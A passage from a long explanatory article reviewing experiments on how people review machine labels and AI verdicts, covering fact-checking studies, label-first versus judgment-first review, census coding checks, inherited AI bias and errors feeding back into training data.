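| No AI help | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

Showing raters only the search results and quotes helped when the model's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts helped when the model was right, but when it was wrong, raters did much worse than people with no AI help. This makes sense if the model often found the right material but reached the wrong verdict from it, since raters who saw only the material could still interpret it correctly.

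Other displays showed the verdict without the quotes or reasoning. Raters who saw the verdict with the model's confidence did significantly worse than unaided people on the sentences the model got wrong. Raters who saw only the verdict also did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to detect a modest drop, so the verdict alone may still make people less accurate on these sentences.

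In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus worth an hour's pay for getting at least 80 percent right. On the sentences the model got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61 to 67 percent, but raters who saw the model's quotes, reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters offered the same bonus. Laziness is therefore unlikely to fully explain why raters adopt the model's wrong verdicts.

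The benefit of showing only the evidence is less certain than the harm from wrong verdicts. Of the nine displays compared with the unaided group, only this one produced a significant improvement (p = 0.023). If none of the displays had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would still be about 19 percent.

The search results and quotes also stopped making a significant difference on the difficult sentences when the researchers later tested raters from the same pool who had more practice. These raters scored 74.1 percent without help, and the full display, with the verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0 percent.

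Practice may also explain much of the study's main result. Jain and colleagues used the model's verdicts on sentences where it was confident and the majority vote of human raters on the rest. The combined verdicts were correct on 89.3 percent of all sentences when raters worked unaided and 91.3 percent when they saw the evidence. But the evidence group worked later, and anyone who had taken part before could join it. In the last round, where both groups had practice, the combined verdicts were correct on 90.3 percent of sentences with unaided raters and 90.5 percent with raters who saw the evidence.

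### Evidence beside a verdict

In both experiments that showed people evidence along with the model's verdict, they still did badly on the items the model got wrong. They were right on 43 percent of those items with GPT-3.5's explanation and the Wikipedia paragraphs, and on about 45 percent with Gemini's quotes, reasoning and verdicts. Si and colleagues found that people given both the explanation and the paragraphs took 2.7 minutes per claim, about as long as people given the paragraphs alone, so they probably did look at the paragraphs. A plausible explanation is that people who already know the verdict read the evidence as support for it.

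People seem to have been more careful in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which showed 208 crowdworkers eight claims with verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model from 2024. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to see two pieces of evidence for each claim, and 64 percent opened both for every claim. Participants chose to use 73 percent of the right verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones.

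That 36 percent is much lower than the 65 percent in the experiment by Si and colleagues, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Warren's participants chose between using the verdict and asking for more research, rather than between "true" and "false", so they had a safe option when in doubt. The model was also wrong half the time, so they had good reason to become suspicious. Everyone in Warren's experiment could see the evidence, so it can't show how many wrong verdicts people would have accepted without that evidence.

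Written explanations made no significant difference to how often participants used wrong verdicts, but they replaced some of the checking. Of the participants who saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83 percent opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who saw a written explanation.

In an early trial, Warren and colleagues asked people to decide whether each claim was true or false, without a time limit. The people they observed often focused on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that participants would engage with the model's output. This suggests that the question people are asked affects how much they rely on the verdict.

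*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people search for information with chatbots, found that some participants accepted answers without checking them, even though they had tools to do so. Others checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. People also agreed more often with a chatbot with a warm manner, specifically when its information was wrong.

### Does a better model solve the problem?

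The experiments described here used models from 2023 and 2024. A current model with access to search would make fewer mistakes on most of these claims. If the model is nearly always right, relying on it should help people judge claims accurately.

Si and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this argument. The table shows what would happen if people behaved exactly as they did with GPT-3.5 and only the number of claims the model gets right, out of 100, changed.

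| | Model right on 78 | Model right on 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, claim only | 58 | 60 |
| Correct answers, Wikipedia paragraphs | 74 | 78 |
| Correct answers, explanation | 76 | 84 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, explanation | 14 | 3 |

The reply is right about total accuracy. With the better model, people who see the explanation answer more claims correctly and accept fewer wrong verdicts. People are more accurate overall with the explanation than with the paragraphs when the model is right on more than about 70 percent of claims. By the same calculation, people in the DeepMind study are more accurate with the full set of quotes, reasoning and verdicts than with the search results and quotes when the model is right on more than about 74 percent. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays worked better than quotes on sentences where the model was more confident.

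Studies of other tasks also suggest that advice helps on balance when the adviser is usually right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets on tasks from judging headlines to diagnosing skin cancer. The AI was right 77 percent of the time, and their estimates imply that its advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points where it was right and lowered it by about 5.3 where it was wrong. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received replies from a model moved closer to the truth on average than people in a control group.

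But the reviewers in the table don't improve on the model's accuracy. A model that is right on 95 claims would score 95 on its own, but people who review its explanations would score 84, mostly because they reject 12 of its correct verdicts. On the five claims the model gets wrong, they are right only 35 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for people who never saw an explanation. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but reviewers don't catch a larger share of them.

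People might well get worse at catching the model's mistakes. Suppose that after a long run of correct verdicts, they accept 95 percent of whatever the model says. Their total accuracy rises from 84 to about 90 percent because they reject fewer correct verdicts, so by that measure alone the review seems to be working better. But they now accept nearly five wrong verdicts per 100 claims instead of about three, so almost every mistake gets through.

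The mistakes that remain as models improve may also be harder to spot. Even without help, people in both studies did worse on the items the model got wrong than on those it got right, by 12 points with GPT-3.5 and 10 with Gemini. A better model will probably make fewer easy mistakes, leaving mostly errors on difficult claims, where people can least trust their own judgment.

Whether this matters depends on how much harm each mistake does. A reader who checks trivia can reasonably accept a model that is right 95 percent of the time. A newsroom might care far more about publishing one false accusation than about delaying ten correct claims. It could be better off with the paragraphs, even though they lead to fewer correct answers overall.

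### When the verdict only looks wrong

As models improve, mistakes in the gold standard make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Suppose the gold standard is wrong on two claims out of 100 and the model is right on both. Those two claims are about 9 percent of the model's apparent errors if it has 22, but 40 percent if it has five. A study would count people who accept the model's verdict on these claims as misled, even though they are correct.

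*NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI-written news reports, suggests this is a practical problem. Experts who checked the factual claims in the reports agreed only moderately (0.39 after correction for chance). An AI judge tended to reject claims the experts had accepted, much as ChatGPT 3.5 often failed to confirm true headlines. Fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60 percent of these cases, the AI judge was right or the fact-checkers could identify an ambiguity in the claim. One report, for example, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

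This probably affects the main experiments to different degrees. Si and colleagues used claims that came with the Wikipedia sentences needed to verify them, so serious disputes should be rare. Jain and colleagues used majority verdicts from three trained raters, which they found very accurate when they reviewed some of them. But they focused on the sentences on which the model was least consistent, and some of those may be ambiguous for people too. Part of the drop from 61.5 to about 45 percent could then come from raters who moved towards a defensible verdict. Fact-checkers could estimate how large that part is by re-examining the sentences the model supposedly got wrong, without seeing its verdict.

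In professional fact-checking, more than one person may also have to accept a model's wrong verdict before it becomes final. Most of the fact-checkers in *Show Me the Work* (2025) said that the final verdict was not one person's responsibility. The experiments described here mostly measured people who judged alone, so they can't show how often a colleague would have caught the mistake. The colleague's chance of catching it would depend partly on whether they had also seen the model's verdict first.

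## Do the machine's errors survive human review?

When reviewers have finished with a set of yes-or-no labels, a wrong label can remain for only two reasons. Either the machine was wrong and the reviewer accepted its label, or the machine was right and the reviewer changed it. The error rate of the finished labels is therefore

final error = q·u + (1 − q)·o

where q is the machine's error rate, u is the undercorrection rate and o is the overcorrection rate.

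Suppose a program labels 1,000 posts as toxic or harmless and gets 100 wrong (q = 0.10). Reviewers who see its labels first accept half of the wrong ones (u = 0.50) and change 2 percent of the right ones (o = 0.02). They leave 50 of the machine's errors and add 18 of their own, so 6.8 percent of the final labels are wrong. If people working without the machine's labels would get 8 percent wrong, label-first review is more accurate. But 50 of its 68 errors are on posts the machine also got wrong, compared with about 8 of the 80 errors unaided people would make if their mistakes were unrelated to the machine's.

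The advantage in accuracy disappears once u passes 0.62, because the final error is then above 8 percent.

A more accurate program lowers the final error, but review can then add more errors than it removes. If the program gets only 20 posts wrong and reviewers behave as before, they remove ten errors and add nearly 20. At these rates, review increases the number of errors whenever the program is wrong on less than about 3.8 percent of posts. Both rates would probably change as people came to trust the program.

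With more than two categories, the formula needs another term because a reviewer can spot a wrong label and replace it with a different wrong one.

### Why a majority vote may not help

Many projects have several people label each text and keep the majority's answer. This works well against scattered mistakes, because two people rarely make the same one, but much less well against a wrong machine label that everyone in the group has seen. The table extends the example to groups of three and five and gives the number of errors per 1,000 posts, assuming that people make their mistakes independently.

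| | One person | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 80 | 18 | 5 |
| Label-first | 68 | 51 | 50 |
| Machine errors included in the label-first figure | 50 | 50 | 50 |

One label-first reviewer does better than one unaided person, but three unaided people do better than any number of label-first reviewers. Having label-first reviewers vote removes nearly all the overcorrections, but it removes no more of the machine's errors than a single reviewer does. If each reviewer's chance of accepting a wrong label, u, is 0.50, a majority's chance is also 0.50. If u were 0.30, a majority of three would accept only 22 percent of the wrong labels, compared with 30 percent for a single reviewer. If u were 0.62, the majority would accept 68 percent, which is more than a single reviewer would.

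The unaided figures are a best case, because people make some of the same mistakes on difficult texts. But a machine can also mislabel an easy text, and showing everyone that label can lead them to make the same mistake.

### Checking another clerk's code

Statistical offices faced this problem long before they used language models. When someone writes an occupation on a census form, one clerk gives it a code number and a second clerk checks the code. Survey researchers call this check dependent verification when the second clerk sees the first clerk's code and decides whether to keep it. It is label-first review in which a person, rather than a machine, supplies the first label. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, writes that checkers tended to leave wrong codes unchanged. The office's rule of thumb was that half of the errors would survive.

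Measurements from the 1965 Swedish census suggest that this was about right. In 1967, three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of forms that had already gone through dependent verification. Lyberg treated the code that most of them chose as correct. In one part of the sample, the check reduced the first clerks' errors in coding people's relationship to the head of the household from 19 to nine, or by 53 percent. For industry, which had a more complicated three-digit code, it reduced errors from 80 to 53, or by only 34 percent.

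The checkers may have introduced some of the 53 remaining errors, so the undercorrection rate for industry was at most 66 percent. Lyberg adds that the benchmark probably exaggerates the failure, because it counted a code as wrong even when one of the three skilled coders had chosen it. The study also had no group of checkers who worked without seeing the first code. Industry is hard to code, so the checkers might have made some of the same mistakes on their own.

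Lyberg thought that checkers caught a fairly stable share of errors, and concluded that the best clerks should code rather than check, which managers resisted. Suppose one group of clerks gets 10 percent of codes wrong and another gets 20 percent wrong, and both catch half of the errors they check. If the weaker group codes and the stronger group checks, 10 percent of the final codes are wrong. If they swap jobs, only 5 percent are. Likewise, halving a program's error rate halves the number of machine errors that survive review, as long as the undercorrection rate u stays the same. Halving u instead would remove just as many.

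The type of error matters as well as the number. Lyberg points out that scattered coding errors partly cancel out in totals, while systematic ones can seriously distort them. If some clerks code nurses as carers and others code carers as nurses, the totals for both may still be about right, but a program that always codes nurses as carers will undercount nurses. Scattered errors distort other statistics, such as the number of people who change occupation. In an early study of the Swedish labour force survey, only 40 percent of the apparent moves between major occupation groups were real, and the rest were coding errors. A program that made the same mistake every time would create fewer false moves, even though its totals were wrong.

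By 1986, Statistics Sweden had largely replaced dependent verification with independent verification, in which several clerks code the same answer without seeing each other's codes and the majority code is used. The 1960 US census used three coders. In 1970, the American and Swedish censuses saved money by bringing in the third coder only when the first two disagreed. In tests that Lyberg cites, the occupation codes on which independent coders agreed were wrong in 0.7 to 1.8 percent of cases. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, caution that independent verification costs more, is harder to run and still misses some errors.

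Independent coders can also share a mistake. In Lyberg's example from the coding of causes of death, one instruction assigns code 111 to a certain diagnosis, and a later one changes the code to 123 if a second diagnosis is present. Two clerks who stop reading after the first instruction will outvote a third who reads both. Staff at the US health department tested whether poor coders generally harmed good ones in this way and concluded that they did not. Clerks who work separately make the same mistake only when something in the task leads them to it, whereas a wrong machine label shows every coder the same wrong answer before they decide.

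### What makes reviewers miss errors?

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 participants each check ten greenhouse-gas figures. The researchers randomly varied three features of the task and measured performance on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. They based the experiment on 2012 work by Lyberg and colleagues, which attributes missed errors to people's wish to save effort, their use of mental shortcuts and their trust in sources they like. The preprint dates from September 2025 and the journal version from April 2026.

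To test the effect of effort, the researchers required half of the participants to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These participants made fewer corrections, accepting more wrong figures but rejecting fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others. In a regression that controlled for other factors, the difference in accuracy was no longer significant, but the drop in rejections of right figures was significant.

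So the extra work made people worse at catching the machine's errors without making them less accurate overall. Only three of the seven figures were right, which gave people few chances to overcorrect. In the formula, o is multiplied by (1 − q), which was about 0.43 in this experiment but is 0.90 for a program that is wrong on one label in ten. In a real project with such a program, making corrections laborious could improve the dataset's accuracy while leaving more of the machine's errors in it. To avoid the drop in corrections, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them.

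To test the effect of first impressions, the researchers made the first three figures all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. This had no meaningful effect on how people handled the other seven. They also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 payment for being among the most accurate 10 percent, but this had no meaningful effect either. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or people may already have been doing their best. The larger bonus in the Google DeepMind experiment on fact-checking also did not stop raters from adopting wrong verdicts.

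People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any of these three features. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The half with less favourable attitudes caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But the study did not assign attitudes at random, so sceptical people may differ in other ways that make them better checkers. Participants who had not taken the survey performed about as well as those with favourable attitudes. Beck and colleagues suggest that AI researchers who review the output of their own systems may be especially likely to miss errors, since they tend to view AI favourably.

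The kind of error made the largest difference of all. The table shows how often people caught each kind.

| Error in the suggested figure | Caught (percent) |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits, such as two confused numerals | 82 |
| Right table, but wrong year or wrong category of emissions | about 77 |
| Figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31 |

These rates correspond to undercorrection rates of 18, about 23 and 69 percent. In the example of 1,000 posts, label-first review would therefore be better than unaided work if all the machine's mistakes were as easy to see as a wrong digit, and worse if they were all as hard to see as a breach of the definitions. A tool's overall undercorrection rate is an average across the kinds of mistakes it makes, so it will change when the mix of mistakes changes.

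Difficulty also led people to reject right answers. One suggested figure, from a BlackBerry report, was correct, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21 percent of participants judged it correctly.

The material was tables rather than prose, and each question had one right answer. A reviewer can catch a wrong digit by finding the number in the table, but a label such as "toxic" or "basing decisions on data" usually can't be checked so simply. The figures that broke the definitions are the closest match to such labels, because the reviewer has to understand and apply a rule to check them. If that comparison holds, undercorrection in text labelling could be nearer to 69 percent than to 18 percent.

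### Errors that no single case reveals

Some machine errors exist only as a pattern across many cases. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied one such pattern, racial bias in hiring recommendations. In their experiment, 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and then chose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth lacked the qualifications. The four qualified résumés were about equally good. Anyone who picked three of those four men had to favour one group, because they took two men from it and only one from the other.

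Everyone did the first round without recommendations. In the next three, they saw recommendations that treated the groups equally, favoured one group moderately, or favoured one group completely. The researchers invented the recommendations but took the moderate level of bias from tests of three real language models. For some participants the bias followed common stereotypes about race and status, and for others it went against them. The table gives the estimated percentage of choices that favoured the white candidates.

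| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 41 |
| Equal | 49 | 54 |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75 | 70 |
| Completely favoured white candidates | 90 | 85 |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25 | 23 |
| Completely favoured the other group | 9 | 14 |

People followed the moderate bias almost exactly. For high-status jobs, about 74 percent of the moderately biased recommendations favoured white candidates, as did 75 percent of people's choices. People resisted complete bias slightly more. The round without recommendations always came first, but practice can't explain these results because opposite recommendations moved people's choices in opposite directions.

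Since the candidates were equally good, no single choice was a mistake, so an undercorrection rate would make no sense. The bias becomes visible only when someone adds up the choices. A toxicity program that flags borderline posts more often in one dialect than in another creates the same problem. Each flag may look defensible, and a reviewer who accepts most of them will pass on the bias without approving an obviously wrong label.

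The design probably made the recommendations unusually influential. People had little time and four similar résumés, so they had few other reasons to prefer anyone. The researchers also excluded rounds where someone chose the unqualified candidate, which reduced 2,300 rounds to 1,955. The simulated AI never recommended that candidate, so this may have removed some rounds where people were ignoring its advice. The researchers had to drop another 429 rounds because of a mistake in how often the recommendations favoured each group.

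The recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor quality. Among these participants, the probability of favouring white candidates for high-status jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the recommendations completely favoured the other group. This analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason not to rely on reviewers' own reports of how much a machine influenced them.

Whether participants began with a test of their unconscious associations had a significant effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the direct comparisons between the two task orders was significant. The University of Washington's summary of the experiment therefore overstates the evidence when it reports that bias dropped by 13 percent when participants took the test first.

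### Influence after the label is gone

A reviewer may learn a machine's mistakes and repeat them when working without it. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, using images of imaginary tissue samples with dark and light cells. Participants learned a simple rule, for example that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was diseased, and had to pass a practice test. Then they classified 60 samples. Some participants also saw labels from a fictitious AI, which were right for 50 samples and wrong for the ten that had one particular mixture of cells.

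In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of these ten samples, compared with 0.69 for those who worked unaided. Most people resisted most of the wrong labels, perhaps because they could check them against the colours. In a second experiment, 199 people classified 60 samples and then another 25 without help. Vicente and Matute report that in these last 25, people who had worked with the AI made its characteristic mistake, even though they had learned the correct rule at the start.

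A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), reports that warning people about possible AI errors reduces this effect. It also describes a case study by Kwong and others in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found a gradual version of the same influence. In each trial, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. Before seeing any AI answers, participants called 49.9 percent of the sets sad. In the next 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the answer of an AI biased towards "sad", and could then change theirs. They switched about a third of the time when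 the AI's answer differed from theirs.

Participants' first answers changed too, although they gave each one before seeing the AI's answer for that set. The share of "sad" first answers rose from 50.7 percent in the first block of trials with the AI to 61.4 percent in the last. The shift was smaller when the researchers told participants that the AI's answers came from another person. Glickman and Sharot also found that learning from an accurate AI improved people's judgments.

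Both experiments used images and artificial tasks, so they don't measure how strongly annotators adopt a program's interpretation of texts. But they show that in experiments on text, someone who has already corrected a few hundred machine labels may no longer be a true unaided control, even when the labels are hidden.

### Errors in the next model's training data

An error that survives review can return through the next model's training data, and Glickman and Sharot's biased AI came from a cycle of this kind. Fifty people first judged sets of faces and called 53 percent of the sets sad. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it called 65 percent of new sets sad, increasing the bias from three percentage points to 15. People who learned from the same kind of answers called 55 percent of new sets sad, which was not significantly more than the first group.

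The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy, with only 63 percent correct. If a program can't predict a person's answer from the faces, it will be right most often if it chooses the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation with two more sets of labels, each 53 percent "sad". A classifier trained on nearly perfect labels kept the bias at three points, while one trained on random labels classified every set of faces as sad.

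Labels for toxicity or themes are also noisy, so a model trained on them could exaggerate a slight bias the way a small image classifier can, although current language models learn differently. When reviewers see the machine's label first, their review reduces the noise but leaves consistent errors, like the repeated tagging mistakes in treebanks.

Beck and colleagues warn about this cycle but did not test it. If each new model learned exactly those machine errors that survived in its training data, and reviewers accepted half of them each time, review would gradually clean up the data. Of 100 original errors, 50 would survive the first round of review, 25 the second and about 12 the third.

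The result is worse if some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 40 of the 100 errors are as visible as a wrong digit and 60 are as hard to see as a breach of the definitions, and reviewers accept them at the rates that Beck and colleagues measured. About 49 errors survive the first round, nearly the same as before. But 30 survive the second and 20 the third, and almost all of those 20 are breaches of the definitions. In each round, reviewers remove the errors they can recognise, and the model learns the others again. If the model also exaggerates the remaining errors, or reviewers have begun to make them too, they will disappear even more slowly or may spread.

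A project may not notice any of this if it also tests its models on reviewed labels, because those labels inflate a program's score, as they did for parsers and language models. In the example of 1,000 posts, the program is right on 900, but reviewers kept 932 of its labels, so it scores 93.2 percent against the reviewed labels. An annotator who labelled every post correctly would also score 93.2 percent, because 68 of the reviewed labels are wrong. If the reviewers had accepted more than half of the program's wrong labels, the program would have scored higher than the perfect annotator.

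## Does it help to judge before seeing the label?

Judging a text before seeing the machine's label may help keep the machine's errors out of the final labels. Someone who first records "not toxic" for "You people never learn" has read the post without the machine's influence. But they may then defend their answer even when the machine's label is right. Whether judging first helps depends largely on how people respond when the machine's label differs from theirs.

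### Verdicts from written testimony

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing this on texts. Its experiment imitated RisCanvi, a program that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see the program's rating before they confirm or change it, and by one report they disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time.

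In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its first two ratings matched the statements, and its third contradicted them. Half of the participants confirmed or changed the AI's rating and then gave their own judgment with the rating hidden. The other half did the same steps in reverse order. The table shows the percentage who were right about the third case.

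| | Label-first | Judgment-first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, AI's rating off the screen | 36.8 | 66.2 |
| Decision with AI's wrong rating on the screen | 34.2 | 43.2 |

The large gap in the first row measures the harm done by the wrong rating, not the benefit of judging first, because it compares people who had seen the rating with people who had not seen it yet. The second row compares the decisions that an office like the Catalan one would keep, and its nine-point difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 49 judgment-first participants who were right at first, at least 17 gave up their correct answer after seeing the rating.

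Few people adopted the wrong rating outright (15 in the label-first group and 10 in the judgment-first group). Most others who erred chose "medium", which counted as an error because the statements clearly favoured one side. Wrong advice seems to have made people unsure more often than it convinced them. The result might be different for reviewers who must choose between "toxic" and "not toxic", because they have no middle option.

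The AI's correct ratings improved people's accuracy about as much as its wrong rating reduced it. Among people who saw the ratings first, 63.2 percent correctly judged both cases that the AI had rated correctly, compared with 35.1 percent of people who had not yet seen the ratings.

A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, used nine clearer cases and a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI's rating pointed to guilt, people who had seen the rating put the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 for those who had not. The wrong rating had some effect even on these easy cases, though the average stayed well on the side of innocence.

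### Radiologists who kept their first answer

People stuck to their first answers far more in an experiment with X-ray images. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image, and eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's. The AI, a combination of eight neural networks, got 94 percent of the findings right, judged by the majority view of at least ten other radiologists.

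The judgment-first group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about 5 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time for people who judged sets of faces in the experiment on biased AI.

The radiologists would usually have done better to switch. In the end, the judgment-first group was right on 90 percent of findings and agreed with the AI on 89 percent. Every answer was yes or no, so whenever a radiologist and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. The figures imply that it was the AI in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. (The X-rays were chosen to be difficult, and the radiologists who set the standard often disagreed among themselves, so some of the "errors" are debatable.)

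Radiologists who saw the label first were right on 91 percent of findings, about the same as those who judged first. The difference between the two orders is slightly larger when the results are split by whether the AI was right. The table gives accuracy in percent for the findings on which the lead radiologist expected the least disagreement.

| | Label-first | Judgment-first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96 | 94 |
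| AI wrong | 62 | 66 |

These differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. If they are correct, judging first improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings, and an AI with that error rate would rarely be worth using.

Judging first made no clear difference to the time taken. The two groups' median times per image differed by 13 seconds, which could easily be due to chance, and their average times were almost the same. But the radiologists who judged first felt that the AI sped them up less, and they called it useful on only 17 percent of images, compared with 36 percent for those who saw the label first. If an organisation adopts this order, its reviewers may stop paying attention to the tool.

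The two experiments may have produced different results on clinging because their second steps were different. Agudo's participants had to confirm or change the AI's rating, so keeping their own answer could mean overruling the AI. The radiologists' answers stayed in place unless they went back to change them. If that is the reason, what reviewers have to do to keep their first answer matters as much as whether they give it before seeing the AI's.

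Fogliato and colleagues also mention a 2021 study by Fogliato and two others, in which laypeople predicted outcomes with an algorithm's help. It found no difference between making a prediction before seeing the algorithm's and seeing the algorithm's first.

### Three ways to make people think first

Asking people to answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision and makes people think it through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One asked people for their own answer before showing the AI's, one made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and one showed it only if they clicked a button.

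The 199 participants, all online workers, looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both and gave reasons, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

When the AI was wrong, 49 percent of unaided answers named the right ingredient, but only 8 percent did when people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. The three forcing designs together raised this to 27 percent, reversing a little under half of the drop.

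Across all meals, however, people picked the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with the forcing designs and 56 percent without them. Since they did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done somewhat worse when it was right. The averages imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72 to 67 percent. The radiologists showed the same pattern.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, and the 27 percent is an average over all of them, so it doesn't measure the effect of judging first alone. A plain delay may work about as well, without giving people a first answer to defend.

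Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. The designs helped people who enjoy mental effort more than they helped others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort went from 2 to 11 percent correct on the whole task, including the substitute. The rest went from 3 to 6 percent, which was not a significant improvement.

### Learning from the machine between cases

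The largest of these experiments found a small advantage for judging first. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen had 1,156 people estimate in March 2019 how likely criminal defendants were to be rearrested or miss their trial. Another 732 estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Everyone read 40 short profiles based on real records, and some also saw a statistical model's estimate.

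The score for each estimate was one minus the squared difference between the estimate and what happened. Someone who gave a default an 80 percent chance scored 0.96 if the borrower defaulted and 0.36 if not. The table gives the average scores.

| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Model's estimate shown first | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judgment-first, initial estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
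| Judgment-first, final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The model gave probabilities, and a single outcome can't prove a probability right or wrong, so the scores don't show whether judging first protected people specifically from bad advice.

Judgment-first participants unexpectedly scored higher than the unaided group on their initial estimates, even though neither group had seen the model's estimate for that profile. The judgment-first participants had learned from the model's estimates on earlier profiles. Their higher initial scores account for about two-thirds of their final advantage over the unaided group on defendants and three-quarters on loans.

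This kind of learning is welcome if the model is good, as it was here. But people can also learn a machine's mistakes, as the experiments with tissue samples and faces showed, so a first judgment is fully independent only at the start of a job.

Judging first also reduced a racial difference. People who saw the model's estimate first went above it more for Black defendants than for white ones, by 2.3 percentage points on average. The gap was 0.6 points for people who judged first.

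Only the testimony experiment had people interpret what someone had said, and they were judging a defendant rather than classifying a text. Green and Chen's profiles were lists of facts turned into sentences, and the other two experiments used images. All four suggest that when the advice is usually right, judging first, by itself, changes final accuracy by a few points at most.

### What a recorded first answer is good for

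A project can keep the reviewer's first answer, compare it with the machine's label, and send disagreements to another person instead of letting the same reviewer make the final decision. This uses the reviewer's independent judgment without relying on their willingness to change their mind.

The invented tool that is right on 80 of 100 texts shows why judging first helps. Unaided reviewers disagree with it on 24 texts. Reviewers who see the label first disagree on only 12, because they accept 12 of its 20 wrong labels. A third person who reads only the disagreements will not see those 12 errors.

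The table compares four ways of organising the work, assuming that the third person is right on three-quarters of the disputed texts. In the last row, a second reviewer judges every text without seeing the machine's label or the first reviewer's answer. The result in that row is a best case because it also depends on the two reviewers making their mistakes independently.

| | Readings per 100 texts | Correct answers |
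|---|---|---|
| Label-first, reviewer decides | 100 | 84 |
| Label-first, third person settles disagreements with the tool | 112 | 85 |
| Judgment-first, third person settles disagreements with the tool | 124 | 88 |
| Label-first plus blind second reviewer, third person settles their disagreements | 224 | 90 |

In this example, recording a judgment first achieves two-thirds of the improvement that a blind second reviewer would bring, with about a fifth of the extra readings. The number of readings somewhat understates the extra work, because judging without a label can take longer per text, as it did in treebank annotation. The advantage over label-first review disappears if the third person is right on only half of the disputed texts. The third person also shouldn't know which answer came from the machine, because that could influence the final decision.

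Of these arrangements, the blind second reviewer has been used the longest, since census offices adopted independent coding for much the same reason. It is also the only one that can catch an error the first reviewer shares with the machine. That benefit may justify the cost more easily for a test set, where a few hundred labels determine which model looks best, than for a large training set.

For *WhoSaidIt*, the 2026 dataset about what speakers reveal about themselves, one trained annotator per language labelled the texts before anyone considered the model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed a random selection, along with some of the texts on which the annotator and a model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The random selection matters because reviewing only disagreements would miss any mistake that the annotator and the model both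 made.

The project used this workflow throughout, so it can't show that the workflow produced better labels than label-first review would have. The model also still had some influence. GPT-4o had helped to find patterns in sample sentences, and experts used those patterns to write the detailed guidelines that the annotators followed, so it could affect the dataset through the definition of "adult".

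### More time to decide

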